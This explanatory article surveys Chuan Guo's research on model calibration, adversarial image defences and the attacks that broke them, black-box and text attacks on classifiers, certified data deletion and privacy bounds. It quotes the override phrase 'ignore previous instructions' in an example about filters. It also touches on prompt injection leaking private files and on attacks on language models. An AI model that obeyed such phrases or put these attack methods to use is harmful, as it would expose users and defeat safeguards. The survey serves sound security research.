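# Chuan Guo's research and what it means for trustworthy and safe AI

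## Guo's career and how to check a model's confidence

Chuan Guo (郭川) is a machine-learning researcher who works on the reliability, security and privacy of trained models. With co-authors, Guo has studied whether a neural network's confidence matches its accuracy, how to defend image classifiers against manipulated pictures, how to remove a person's data from a model already trained on it, and how to train language models to ignore malicious instructions.

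Guo studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada, finishing in 2015 with a master's thesis on fingerprinting codes. Guo then completed a doctorate at Cornell in 2020 under Kilian Weinberger and Karthik Sridharan, with the thesis *Threats and Countermeasures in Machine Learning Applications*, and went on to work at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Guo's homepage still lists Meta, but it is out of date. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) lists their affiliation as OpenAI, which announced the paper on March 10, 2026, under the title *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs*. The name Chuan Guo is common, and the computer-science bibliography dblp lists this researcher as "Chuan Guo 0001" to distinguish Guo from eight others, including one at Snap Research and one at Huawei.

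### Guarantees and measurements

The master's thesis, *Fingerprinting Codes and Related Combinatorial Structures*, gives a clear example of a security guarantee, though it is not about machine learning. A publisher who wants to trace leaks hides a different string of marks, a codeword, in each copy of a work. Several buyers may then compare their copies, find where the marks differ, and splice together a new string. A code is "frameproof" if no group up to a given size can splice together the codeword of a buyer outside the group. One simple code gives buyer 1 a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, buyer 2 a 1 in the second position, and so on. A group without buyer 3 holds only copies with a 0 in the third position, so any string it splices also has a 0 there and cannot be buyer 3's codeword. Guo proved that a relatively short binary frameproof code cannot have more codewords than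 positions, so none can serve more buyers than this simple code of the same length.

A guarantee in this sense is a mathematical statement that holds against every attacker or case within stated assumptions. The threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and wants. Here the buyers know their own copies, can alter only the positions where those copies differ, and want to frame someone else. The proof does not cover a buyer who breaks into the publisher's records, because the threat model excludes that attack.

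Even a flawless proof establishes only the statement as written. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They gave an OpenAI model open conjectures in geometric analysis and checked its results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The wording of one problem allowed a parameter to equal zero, in which case the equation imposed no real condition. The model's answer was correct for the problem as written but did not settle the question mathematicians had meant to ask.

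The other kind of support for a safety claim is a measurement from a test. It is evidence about cases like those in the test, and deciding how well it applies to other cases takes judgement. That judgement is harder when there is an attacker, because the attacker picks the cases. A static evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks that do not respond to the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a specific defence. Suppose a filter blocks every message containing the words "ignore previous instructions". It will score perfectly on a static set in which every attack uses those words, but it will fail against an attacker who rephrases them. Researchers often run both kinds of test, and *IH-Challenge* uses both a fixed set of prompts and human testers who adapt as they go.

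### What calibration means

The first machine-learning task involves no attacker at all. A classifier usually gives a confidence along with its answer, and whoever deploys it would like to act on that number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, mention a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector is unsure, and a diagnostic system, which should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both depend on calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

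P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The confidence comes from the last step of the network. For each possible class, the network computes a raw score called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of about 0.94.

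Nobody can check the formal definition directly, since confidence varies continuously and a test set is finite. The usual substitute is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

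Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.70, and 26 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of predictions in each group, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

When Guo and colleagues applied this measure to the image and text classifiers of 2017, most had calibration errors between 4% and 10%. An old five-layer network was well calibrated on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, while a more accurate 110-layer network was far too confident. Greater depth and width, batch normalization (a training technique) and weaker regularization (penalties that keep a network's weights small) were all associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues did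 not claim to have shown that they caused it. They suggested that the problem comes from training networks to minimize the negative log-likelihood, a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still reduce that loss by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test data rose, so the network's probabilities became less reliable as its accuracy improved.

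### Temperature scaling

The remedy that worked best in the paper has a single adjustable number, the temperature T. The procedure is short:

1. Hold out some labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Run the finished network on them and keep the logits. The network's weights stay as they are.
3. Find the T above zero that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on these examples when every logit is divided by T before the softmax.
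4. In use, divide the logits of each new input by that same T.

With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. Confidence drops from about 0.94 to about 0.74. The predicted class stays the same, because dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one the largest. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change accuracy, but whether it improves calibration has to be measured.

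In 2017, temperature scaling reduced calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On Reuters news articles, where the network was already well calibrated, the error rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, raised the CIFAR-100 network's error to 25.49% because it has thousands of parameters and overfits a small held-out set. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), which proposes a replacement for language models, still describes temperature scaling as widely used.

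### How the procedure goes wrong

The score depends on the bins. If the 40 less confident predictions in the example above were right 85% of the time instead of 65%, each of the two bins would have a gap of 0.15, so the error would be 0.15. With all 100 predictions in one bin, average confidence would be 0.85 and accuracy 0.82. The error would then be only 0.03, because overconfidence in one group partly cancels underconfidence in the other. The effect is smaller in real cases. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a standard set of exam questions differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 bins and 20. The model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that binning might have affected their Reuters result.

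A model's confidence can also be unhelpful when its calibration error is low. The model in the first example got 74 of its 100 predictions right overall. If it had given each prediction a confidence of 0.74, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped find the 26 mistakes.

Changes in the data are a more serious problem for anyone running a live system. Guo and colleagues assumed that training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution, but a temperature fitted to sharp daytime photographs may be wrong for blurred ones taken at night. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) treats the original as a method for a single domain and extends it to several. Newer fixes have the same problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an extra round of fine-tuning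 cut a model's calibration error from 34.36% to 14.23% on familiar kinds of question and from 46.94% to 25.49% on unfamiliar ones, where the remaining error was almost twice as large. Operators can measure the error in their own system only by labelling fresh examples from its actual use.

An average can also hide groups for whom the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gives everyone a confidence of 0.80 but is right 95% of the time for half its users and 65% for the other half. The overall calibration error is zero, but each half has a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical models, whose calibration error was substantially higher when the condition was present than when it was absent. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), two language models were much less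 well calibrated in other languages than in English. Both papers recomputed their scores with different numbers of bins and the gaps remained, so binning does not explain them. A practical solution is to report the error for each group that matters, with enough examples in each to make the figure meaningful.

### Are language models calibrated?

A researcher with access to a language model's internals can read the probability it assigns to each possible answer, much as with an image classifier. Anyone else can ask the model how sure it is. After pre-training, when the model has only learned to predict text, the probabilities are a fairly good guide to how often its answers are correct. The further training that turns it into an assistant makes them less reliable.

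*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines, to compare six open-weight models before and after this post-training. Accuracy rose in every case. Calibration error also rose, by an average of 15.8 percentage points in the models' usual chat format. It went from 4.0% to 13.7% for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and from 6.2% to 42.1% for the smallest Gemma 3. Most of the increase came from the training itself, and a few points came from the chat format. Models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias. Presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a confidence is therefore an easy partial fix.

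In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain why reinforcement learning makes models overconfident. Suppose that for some type of question answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Pre-training scores a model by log-likelihood, and the model scores best by giving A a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning rewards each correct answer, so a model that picks A with probability q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average. This is highest at q = 1, so the training pushes the model towards certainty. The argument is convincing, but training on log-likelihood does not prevent overconfidence by itself. The networks of 2017 were trained on it too, and grew overconfident by fitting their training sets almost perfectly. Xie and colleagues also took a small Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and added a round of ordinary supervised training, which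 reduced the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the result applies to the favourable case in which the data do not change.

Tests of stated confidence in the strongest models give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. It avoided bins by using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, which also rewards a model for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Lower is better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. *ConfidenceBench* stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but that model and the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103 after rounding, so the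 evidence is thin. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a clearer warning, since it scored 0.367, worse than Google's older models.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, while the stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much closer to its accuracy. The Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol was much further off on research mathematics. Khaitan and colleagues had it choose open conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, and then try to resolve them. For the 87 that were well posed and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%. Some of that gap may come from the selection, because choosing problems that look easy to the model favors the ones it has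 misjudged. The forecasts were still useful for deciding which problems to try first. The model resolved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, a success rate more than three times that for the rest, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start there. But the forecasts implied a dozen or more solutions among those 17.

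## How to test a defence against manipulated inputs

Calibration describes how a model does on inputs that arrive in the ordinary way. Someone who wants the model to fail can go looking for inputs that make it fail. The best-studied kind is the adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. If a classifier h correctly gives an image x the label y, then x′ is an adversarial example when

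h(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ρ,

where d measures how much the two images differ and ρ is the largest change the attacker may make.

Random testing is a poor way to find manipulated inputs that defeat a defence. A system that fails once in a billion cases has about a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In effect, their guidelines recommend first stating the threat model, then building the defence, attacking it with full knowledge of how it works, and reporting the worst result.

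For an image classifier, the threat model might be that the attacker wants the network to give any wrong label, can change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, and knows everything about the network and its defence. Without a limit on the change, no defence could succeed, because the attacker could swap in a different picture. The assumption of full knowledge comes from cryptography, where designers expect attackers to learn how a system works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

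Testers have to calculate worst-case accuracy image by image. Suppose one attack fools a network on 50 of 100 images and a second attack fools it on the other 50. The network's accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but an attacker who can use both can fool it on every image, so the accuracy to report is 0%.

### Cleaning the image first

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried to remove the perturbation before the picture reached the classifier. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can include small perturbations. Total variation minimization keeps a random selection of the pixels and builds the smoothest picture that fits them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs that resemble the original, so none of the pixels the attacker altered remain.

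They tested these transformations with four standard attacks on ImageNet photographs. Without a transformation, the attacks made an ordinary 50-layer network misclassify nearly every picture. The transformations worked best with networks retrained on transformed pictures. When the attacker had access only to the ordinary network, the best combination classified about 71% of the manipulated pictures correctly, compared with about 75% of clean ones. When the attacker had access to the retrained network but did not know about the transformation, accuracy was at most about 50%.

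These are good results against an attacker who does not know the defence. Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimization and quilting to resist a better-informed attacker, because both involve random choices and are hard to differentiate. But they left attacks designed for these defences to future work.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) built those attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They used the smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues had considered, at which the strongest transformations had kept accuracy above 60%. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the network gave whatever wrong label the attackers chose. After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, they added that the defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know the exact quilting process. That claim is narrower, and a defender who relied on it would have to show that the process could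 stay secret.

### Why hidden gradients mislead

Most attacks on images use the gradient, which gives how fast the network's loss changes as each pixel changes. The attacker moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

Another of the 2017 transformations rounds each pixel to one of eight levels. If the levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.49 becomes 0.43 and a pixel at 0.51 becomes 0.57. At 0.49 the gradient is zero, because a tiny change to the pixel does not change the rounded value, so an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck. But raising the pixel by 0.02 raises the network's input by 0.14. Adversarial examples still exist, even though the usual way of finding them fails.

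Athalye and colleagues got around this with an approximation. They ran each picture through the real transformation, but computed the gradient as if the transformation had left the picture unchanged. The transformed picture is roughly the same as the original, since a defence that altered pictures heavily would ruin the classifier's accuracy. For random transformations, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack.

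They also listed warning signs that a defence is hiding gradients. One is that an attacker with no access to the network's internals does better than one with full access. Another is that larger perturbations do not make the attack more successful. Guo and colleagues had seen something like this with quilting, where accuracy hardly fell as the perturbations grew, and they reported it as a strength. But their attacks did not account for the transformation, so the result was better evidence that the attacks were weak than that quilting was robust.

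Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training, which trains a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, did better. One version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range.

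### When the authors attack their own defence

Two years later, Guo worked on *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019), which did attempt an informed attack on its own defence, a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. The detector measures how much the classifier's output changes when random noise is added to the picture, and how many gradient steps it takes to change the label.

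Natural images tend to pass both tests. Random noise rarely changes their label, yet a gradient search finds a wrong label within a few steps. A typical adversarial image lies just inside the region of the wrong class, so noise easily moves it back out. An attacker can avoid this by pushing the image deeper into that region, but then the gradient search needs many steps to change the label, so the detector rejects the image.

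Yu and colleagues tested the detector against an attacker who knew all of this and tried to fool the classifier and pass every test at once, by minimizing a sum of four terms. With thresholds that wrongly rejected 20% of genuine ImageNet pictures, the detector caught at least 49% of the adversarial ones, while an older detector caught almost none. They concluded that an attacker who passes one of the two tests tends to fail the other.

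Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found images that passed both tests. They made an adversarial image deep inside the wrong class, then blended it with the original until it was close enough to the boundary to pass the step test but still stable under noise. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images.

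The original attack failed because of flaws in its design and code. It combined four goals in one sum, which made them hard to optimize together, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the goal of fooling the classifier had outweighed the other three. They also noticed that two standard versions of the attack, which normally perform within a few percentage points of each other, had success rates of 8.5% and 32% in one setting. The code turned out to omit a standard step that keeps every move the same size. When a classifier is very confident, as poorly calibrated networks often are, its gradient can be tiny, and without that step the attack barely moves. The detector used the same code to count steps, so the omission probably weakened the defence as well.

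Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences and got past every one, though nearly all had already been tested by their developers with an adaptive attack. One defence still kept 37% accuracy under attack, compared with the 55% its developers had reported. An attack can only set an upper limit on a defence's strength, and developers have little reason to look for a stronger attack once their own fails. A buyer should therefore ask who else has attacked the defence, and whether they had the code and the trained model. Running a standard tool is not enough. The leading automated attack of 2020 had also been tried on four of the thirteen defences, and in two cases it only partly succeeded where the hand-designed attacks broke the defence completely.

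### Using attacks to measure cost

Guo also designed attacks, which help measure how much work an attacker has to do. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who cannot see inside the network and learns only the confidence it gives each label. The attack makes a small random change to the image and keeps it if confidence in the correct label falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite change, and if that fails too, it moves on. The changes are at right angles to one another, so they never cancel out, and after T steps of size ε the total change is at most √T × ε. With steps of 0.2, 400 steps change the image by at most 4.

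On ImageNet, the version of the attack that changes individual pixels needed an average of 1,665 queries and succeeded on 98.6% of images. The version that makes smooth changes across the whole picture needed 1,283 and succeeded on 97.8%. The medians were lower, at 944 and 582, because a few difficult images raised the averages. The strongest earlier method in the comparison needed an average of 5,251 queries and succeeded on 80.5%. Guo and colleagues also used the attack to try to remove the top three labels that Google's commercial image-labelling service gave an image. It succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, which then cost $7.50 per image. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes the method as a strong baseline.

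Text is harder to attack than images because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts, so an attacker has no gradient to follow from one word to another. A small edit, such as adding "not", can also reverse the meaning. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) searched for a set of probabilities instead of a single altered sentence. Their attack adjusts the probability of every possible word or word fragment at each position in the text. Probabilities vary smoothly, so the attacker can use gradients to adjust them and then draw sentences from the result. Penalties discourage clumsy wording and changes of meaning.

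The attack cut BERT's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 95.1% to 2.5%. BERT is a widely used language model. Accuracy fell below 10% in almost every combination of three models and five datasets. Sentences prepared on one model also worked on others. Text optimized against GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, lowered BERT's accuracy on the news articles to 8.8%. This took an average of 107 queries, and the attacker needed to see only the label BERT chose.

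Some of these successes are doubtful, because the penalties do not always preserve the meaning. In one example, the first of two sentences is about keeping pesticides below official limits where such limits exist. The attack changes the second from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the model stops treating the two sentences as contradictory. The model's new answer is reasonable, because the second sentence now means something different. A limit on pixel changes mostly prevents this problem with images, but with text someone has to read the results to check that the meaning has not changed.

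### What an imperfect defence is worth

A defence that an expert can break may still be worth having. Yu and colleagues wrote only that their detector "raises the bar", not that it was unbreakable. In 2019, Guo and colleagues similarly noted that an attack is less of a risk if it costs too much or if a limit on queries stops it.

Athalye and colleagues reject this argument when it is applied to computing time. They regard a defence that takes ten seconds to break as no more robust than one that takes one second. Both positions make sense, because a company can limit and charge for the queries it receives but cannot control how long an attacker's own computer runs.

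Claims about a defence's running time and false alarms also have to be tested against an attacker who knows the defence. The 2019 detector took about five seconds to check a genuine picture. At the setting that caught 49% of its developers' own attacks, it rejected one genuine picture in five. It caught none of the manipulated pictures from the attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

Hiding the confidence scores looks more promising. Among the attacks that Guo and colleagues compared in 2019, the best label-only attack needed 30,000 queries on average, about 20 times as many as their own. At Google's price, that would raise the cost from about $2 an image to $45. But the text attack also used only labels, and it needed only about a hundred queries because the attacker did most of the work beforehand on another model. A company that relied on hidden scores would have to test against such attacks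 too.

### From images to language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the field has moved from a hard problem to a harder one. Carlini, who helped break both of Guo's image defences, is a co-author. They write that robustness to small changes in images is still largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though researchers could define success precisely, limit the attacker and search for strong attacks automatically.

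None of this is easy to apply to language models. An attacker who wants a model to produce harmful text can send any prompt, so there is no natural limit to put in the threat model. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often use another language model to judge outputs, which can be wrong or open to attack. Human experts still find stronger attacks than automated searches do, so defenders cannot easily test the worst case. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

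Newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough for many uses. Rando and colleagues accept that layered safeguards have helped protect users and that average-case security may be improving, so their title is stronger than their argument. But they object that worst-case security has barely improved and that complicated, secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test. They recommend that researchers either demonstrate a concrete danger in a real system or work on a narrow, formally defined problem, and say which they are doing.

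## How to delete training data and measure what a model leaks

Deleting one person's data from a trained model is a problem narrow enough to define formally. A company can easily erase a record from its database, but doing so doesn't change any model already trained on that record. The EU's right to be forgotten gives people some control over the use of their data. But Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Making AI Forget You* that for many models, the only way to remove a person's data completely is to retrain on everything else.

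In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) looked for a faster procedure whose result would be nearly indistinguishable from retraining. Training involves randomness, so it can produce many different models, each with some probability. Call the training procedure A, the dataset D, the record to delete x and the removal procedure M. Certified removal requires that for every set T of possible models,

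e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ÷ P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

With ε = 0.1, every outcome must be between about 0.90 and 1.11 times as likely as it would be after retraining. A looser version also allows a small failure probability δ.

The definition is a close relative of differential privacy, which puts a similar condition on training itself. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, it requires

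P(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ T) + δ.

A model trained with differential privacy already behaves almost as if any one person's data had been left out, so its operator can meet a deletion request without changing the model. But differential privacy has to protect everyone in advance, which usually takes a lot of noise, while certified removal deals only with the people who ask for deletion.

### Cancelling a record's influence

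Suppose a model stores one number w, and training picks the w that minimizes the sum of ½(w − x)² over the data. For the data 2, 4 and 9, the best w is the mean, 5. At that value, the gradients of the three records are 3, 1 and −4, which sum to zero. Removing the 9 leaves a gradient of 4. A Newton step divides this gradient by the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as w changes, and subtracts the result from w. Each remaining record contributes a curvature of 1, so the total curvature is 2 and the new w is 5 − 4/2 = 3. Retraining on 2 and 4 would give the same value, their mean.

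The step is exact here because the curvature is constant. In logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, the curvature changes as the weights move, so a small gradient remains after the step. Guo and colleagues proved a limit on the size of this gradient. Let n be the number of records, λ the strength of the penalty on large weights, C the largest gradient one record can contribute, and γ the fastest rate at which one record's curvature can change. Feature vectors have length at most 1.

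The penalty ensures a total curvature of at least λ(n − 1), and the deleted record and its share of the penalty account for a gradient of at most 2C. The step is therefore no longer than 2C ÷ λ(n − 1). Over that distance the curvature changes by at most γ(n − 1) times the length of the step. Multiplying by the length again gives

remaining gradient ≤ γ(n − 1) × (2C ÷ λ(n − 1))² = 4γC² ÷ (λ²(n − 1)).

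More data makes the remaining gradient smaller, but even a tiny one could reveal the deletion, because a retrained model would have none. Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random term, b·w, to the training objective from the start. Every model then has a gradient of −b in the original objective, whether or not anyone has asked for a deletion. If the remaining gradient is at most r and the probability density of b is proportional to e^(−(ε/r)‖b‖), shifting b by at most r changes its density by a factor of at most e^ε, the most the definition allows. With Gaussian noise, the proof gives the version of the definition with δ.

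Each deletion leaves a little more gradient, so the operator keeps a running total of the bounds and retrains when the total exceeds what the noise can mask. If the noise can mask a total of 1 and each deletion adds 0.001, the operator can process a thousand deletions before retraining. More noise allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate.

Guo and colleagues tested this on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, with a linear classifier on top of a network already trained on other pictures. Adding enough noise for more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, more than 250 times faster than the 124 seconds needed for retraining. But the model loses that accuracy before the first deletion request arrives, so an operator who gets one request a month would do better to retrain each time.

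The proof requires a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with no separate dips. Deep networks don't have one, so the method covers only their final linear layer. The layers that feed into it must be trained either on data that nobody will ask to delete or with differential privacy, in which case the privacy guarantee limits the number of deletions. If a company fine-tunes the whole network on its customers' records without differential privacy, the certificate no longer applies.

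Later work has refined the method for simple models. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the record being deleted, for a form of linear regression. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) covers deletions that change the model substantially, using logistic regression as its example. According to *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025), researchers have yet to check whether the assumptions behind such proofs hold for transformers, the networks used in language models.

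### What deletion costs in a full network

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that makes no assumptions about the loss. It limits the overall size of the network's weights, then fine-tunes the network on the remaining data, capping each gradient and adding Gaussian noise at every step. Starting from the original model or from one that never had the deleted data gives nearly indistinguishable results, because the caps limit how far apart the two runs can drift and the noise masks the remaining difference. Ordinary fine-tuning then restores the accuracy.

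Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, deleting a random tenth of the data with ε = 1. On CIFAR-10, accuracy first fell to almost zero, then took 23 passes through the data to reach 50%, compared with 30 for retraining. With a larger network, they applied the method only to the last three layers. The certificate still covers the whole network, because the earlier layers learned only from public data and did not change. This network reached 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Training with differential privacy never got above 20% in 50 passes, even with a much weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 50). They acknowledge that the method is harder to use on very large networks, because it adds noise to every parameter.

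Dolgova and Stich (2026) later applied the method to a small vision transformer in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of fine-tuning did not restore it.

They trace part of the problem to the certificate, which holds for any starting model, even one with random weights. If a few noisy steps from a trained model reliably produced an accurate model, the same steps from random weights would have to produce a similar one, which would make training from scratch just as fast. A method with such a general certificate therefore cannot guarantee good accuracy and also be much faster than retraining.

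Dolgova and Stich instead assume that the original and retrained models start close together, and they add noise to one block of weights at a time. Deleting one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 minutes for retraining, and test accuracy was 83.4% instead of 86.1%. But they estimated the starting distance from ten pairs of training runs, and the guarantee depends on that estimate. An operator would have to repeat it for a different kind of deletion.

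For large language models, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible. Certificates so far cover only the outer parts of these models. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) certify deletions from a linear layer that uses the representations of a frozen 3-billion-parameter model. Earlier proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Over many deletions, rounding can make the stored figures drift, so a model that solves the stored equations perfectly can still be too far from the retrained one. To catch this, Zhao, Wang and colleagues compare the rounded model with exact retraining before release.

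Most practical methods for language models are "local" and have no such certificate, according to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), which also finds that their results depend on the path training took. A model may stop giving an answer and still hold the information. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) estimated how much evidence of deleted records remains, using membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training set. Its lower limit on ε was very small for certified methods but regularly in the tens or higher for the others. An ε of 10 means that some outcome is at least 22,000 times more or less likely than it should be. A company that expects deletion requests would be wise to keep personal data out of the main network.

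### How badly an attacker must guess

A trained model can also reveal data that nobody has asked to delete. An attacker can learn this data by studying the model itself. This is a separate problem from prompt injection, which can trick a running assistant into handing over private files.

Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can guess whether a record was in the training set, which is called membership inference. If the record is equally likely to be in or out, the attacker's guess is correct with a probability of at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), which is about 52% at ε = 0.1 but 88% at ε = 2. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) note in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* that private training methods needed an ε of at least 2 for reasonable accuracy even on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But revealing membership is often harmless. For example, everyone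 is supposed to be in a census, and only their answers are private.

They therefore considered an attacker who wants to rebuild a record. This attacker sees the trained model, knows every other record in the training set, and produces an estimate of the missing one. Suppose the record is a single number between 0 and M, and compare two possible values, z and z′. An unbiased attacker, whose guesses average out to the truth, must guess z on average in one case and z′ in the other. Yet privacy makes the resulting models nearly alike. Guesses based on such similar evidence can have different averages only if they vary widely. A standard result in statistics, the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound, makes this precise:

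variance of the guess ≥ (z′ − z)² ÷ (e^ε − 1).

The ε here comes from Rényi differential privacy of order 2, which averages the squared ratio of probabilities instead of taking the worst ratio. Ordinary differential privacy without a δ implies it with the same ε. Some possible z′ is always at least M/2 away from z, so

mean squared error ≥ M² ÷ (4(e^ε − 1)).

For an age between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, the mean squared error of an attacker's estimate is at least about 391, a typical error of nearly 20 years. At the same ε, an attacker can guess membership correctly up to 88% of the time. Guessing membership takes far less evidence than working out an exact age because there are only two possible answers.

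The 20-year figure applies only to unbiased attackers. A biased attacker who ignores the model and always guesses 50 is exactly right about every 50-year-old. The full theorem also covers biased attackers, but its bound then depends on how strongly their guesses respond to the data. Guo and colleagues evaluated the bounds only for unbiased attackers, and they acknowledge that real attackers use prior knowledge, such as that most images are smooth.

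They also derived a bound for each record separately, using Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the record would change the probabilities of the possible models. This bound can be much higher than the general one. For a classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s with 99.95% accuracy, the general bound gave a minimum squared error of 0.02 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, while the individual bounds were above 1 for every image. The individual bounds apply only to attackers whose guesses are unbiased, meaning correct on average. Such an attacker would do worse than one who guessed mid-grey everywhere, whose squared error would be at most 0.25 per pixel.

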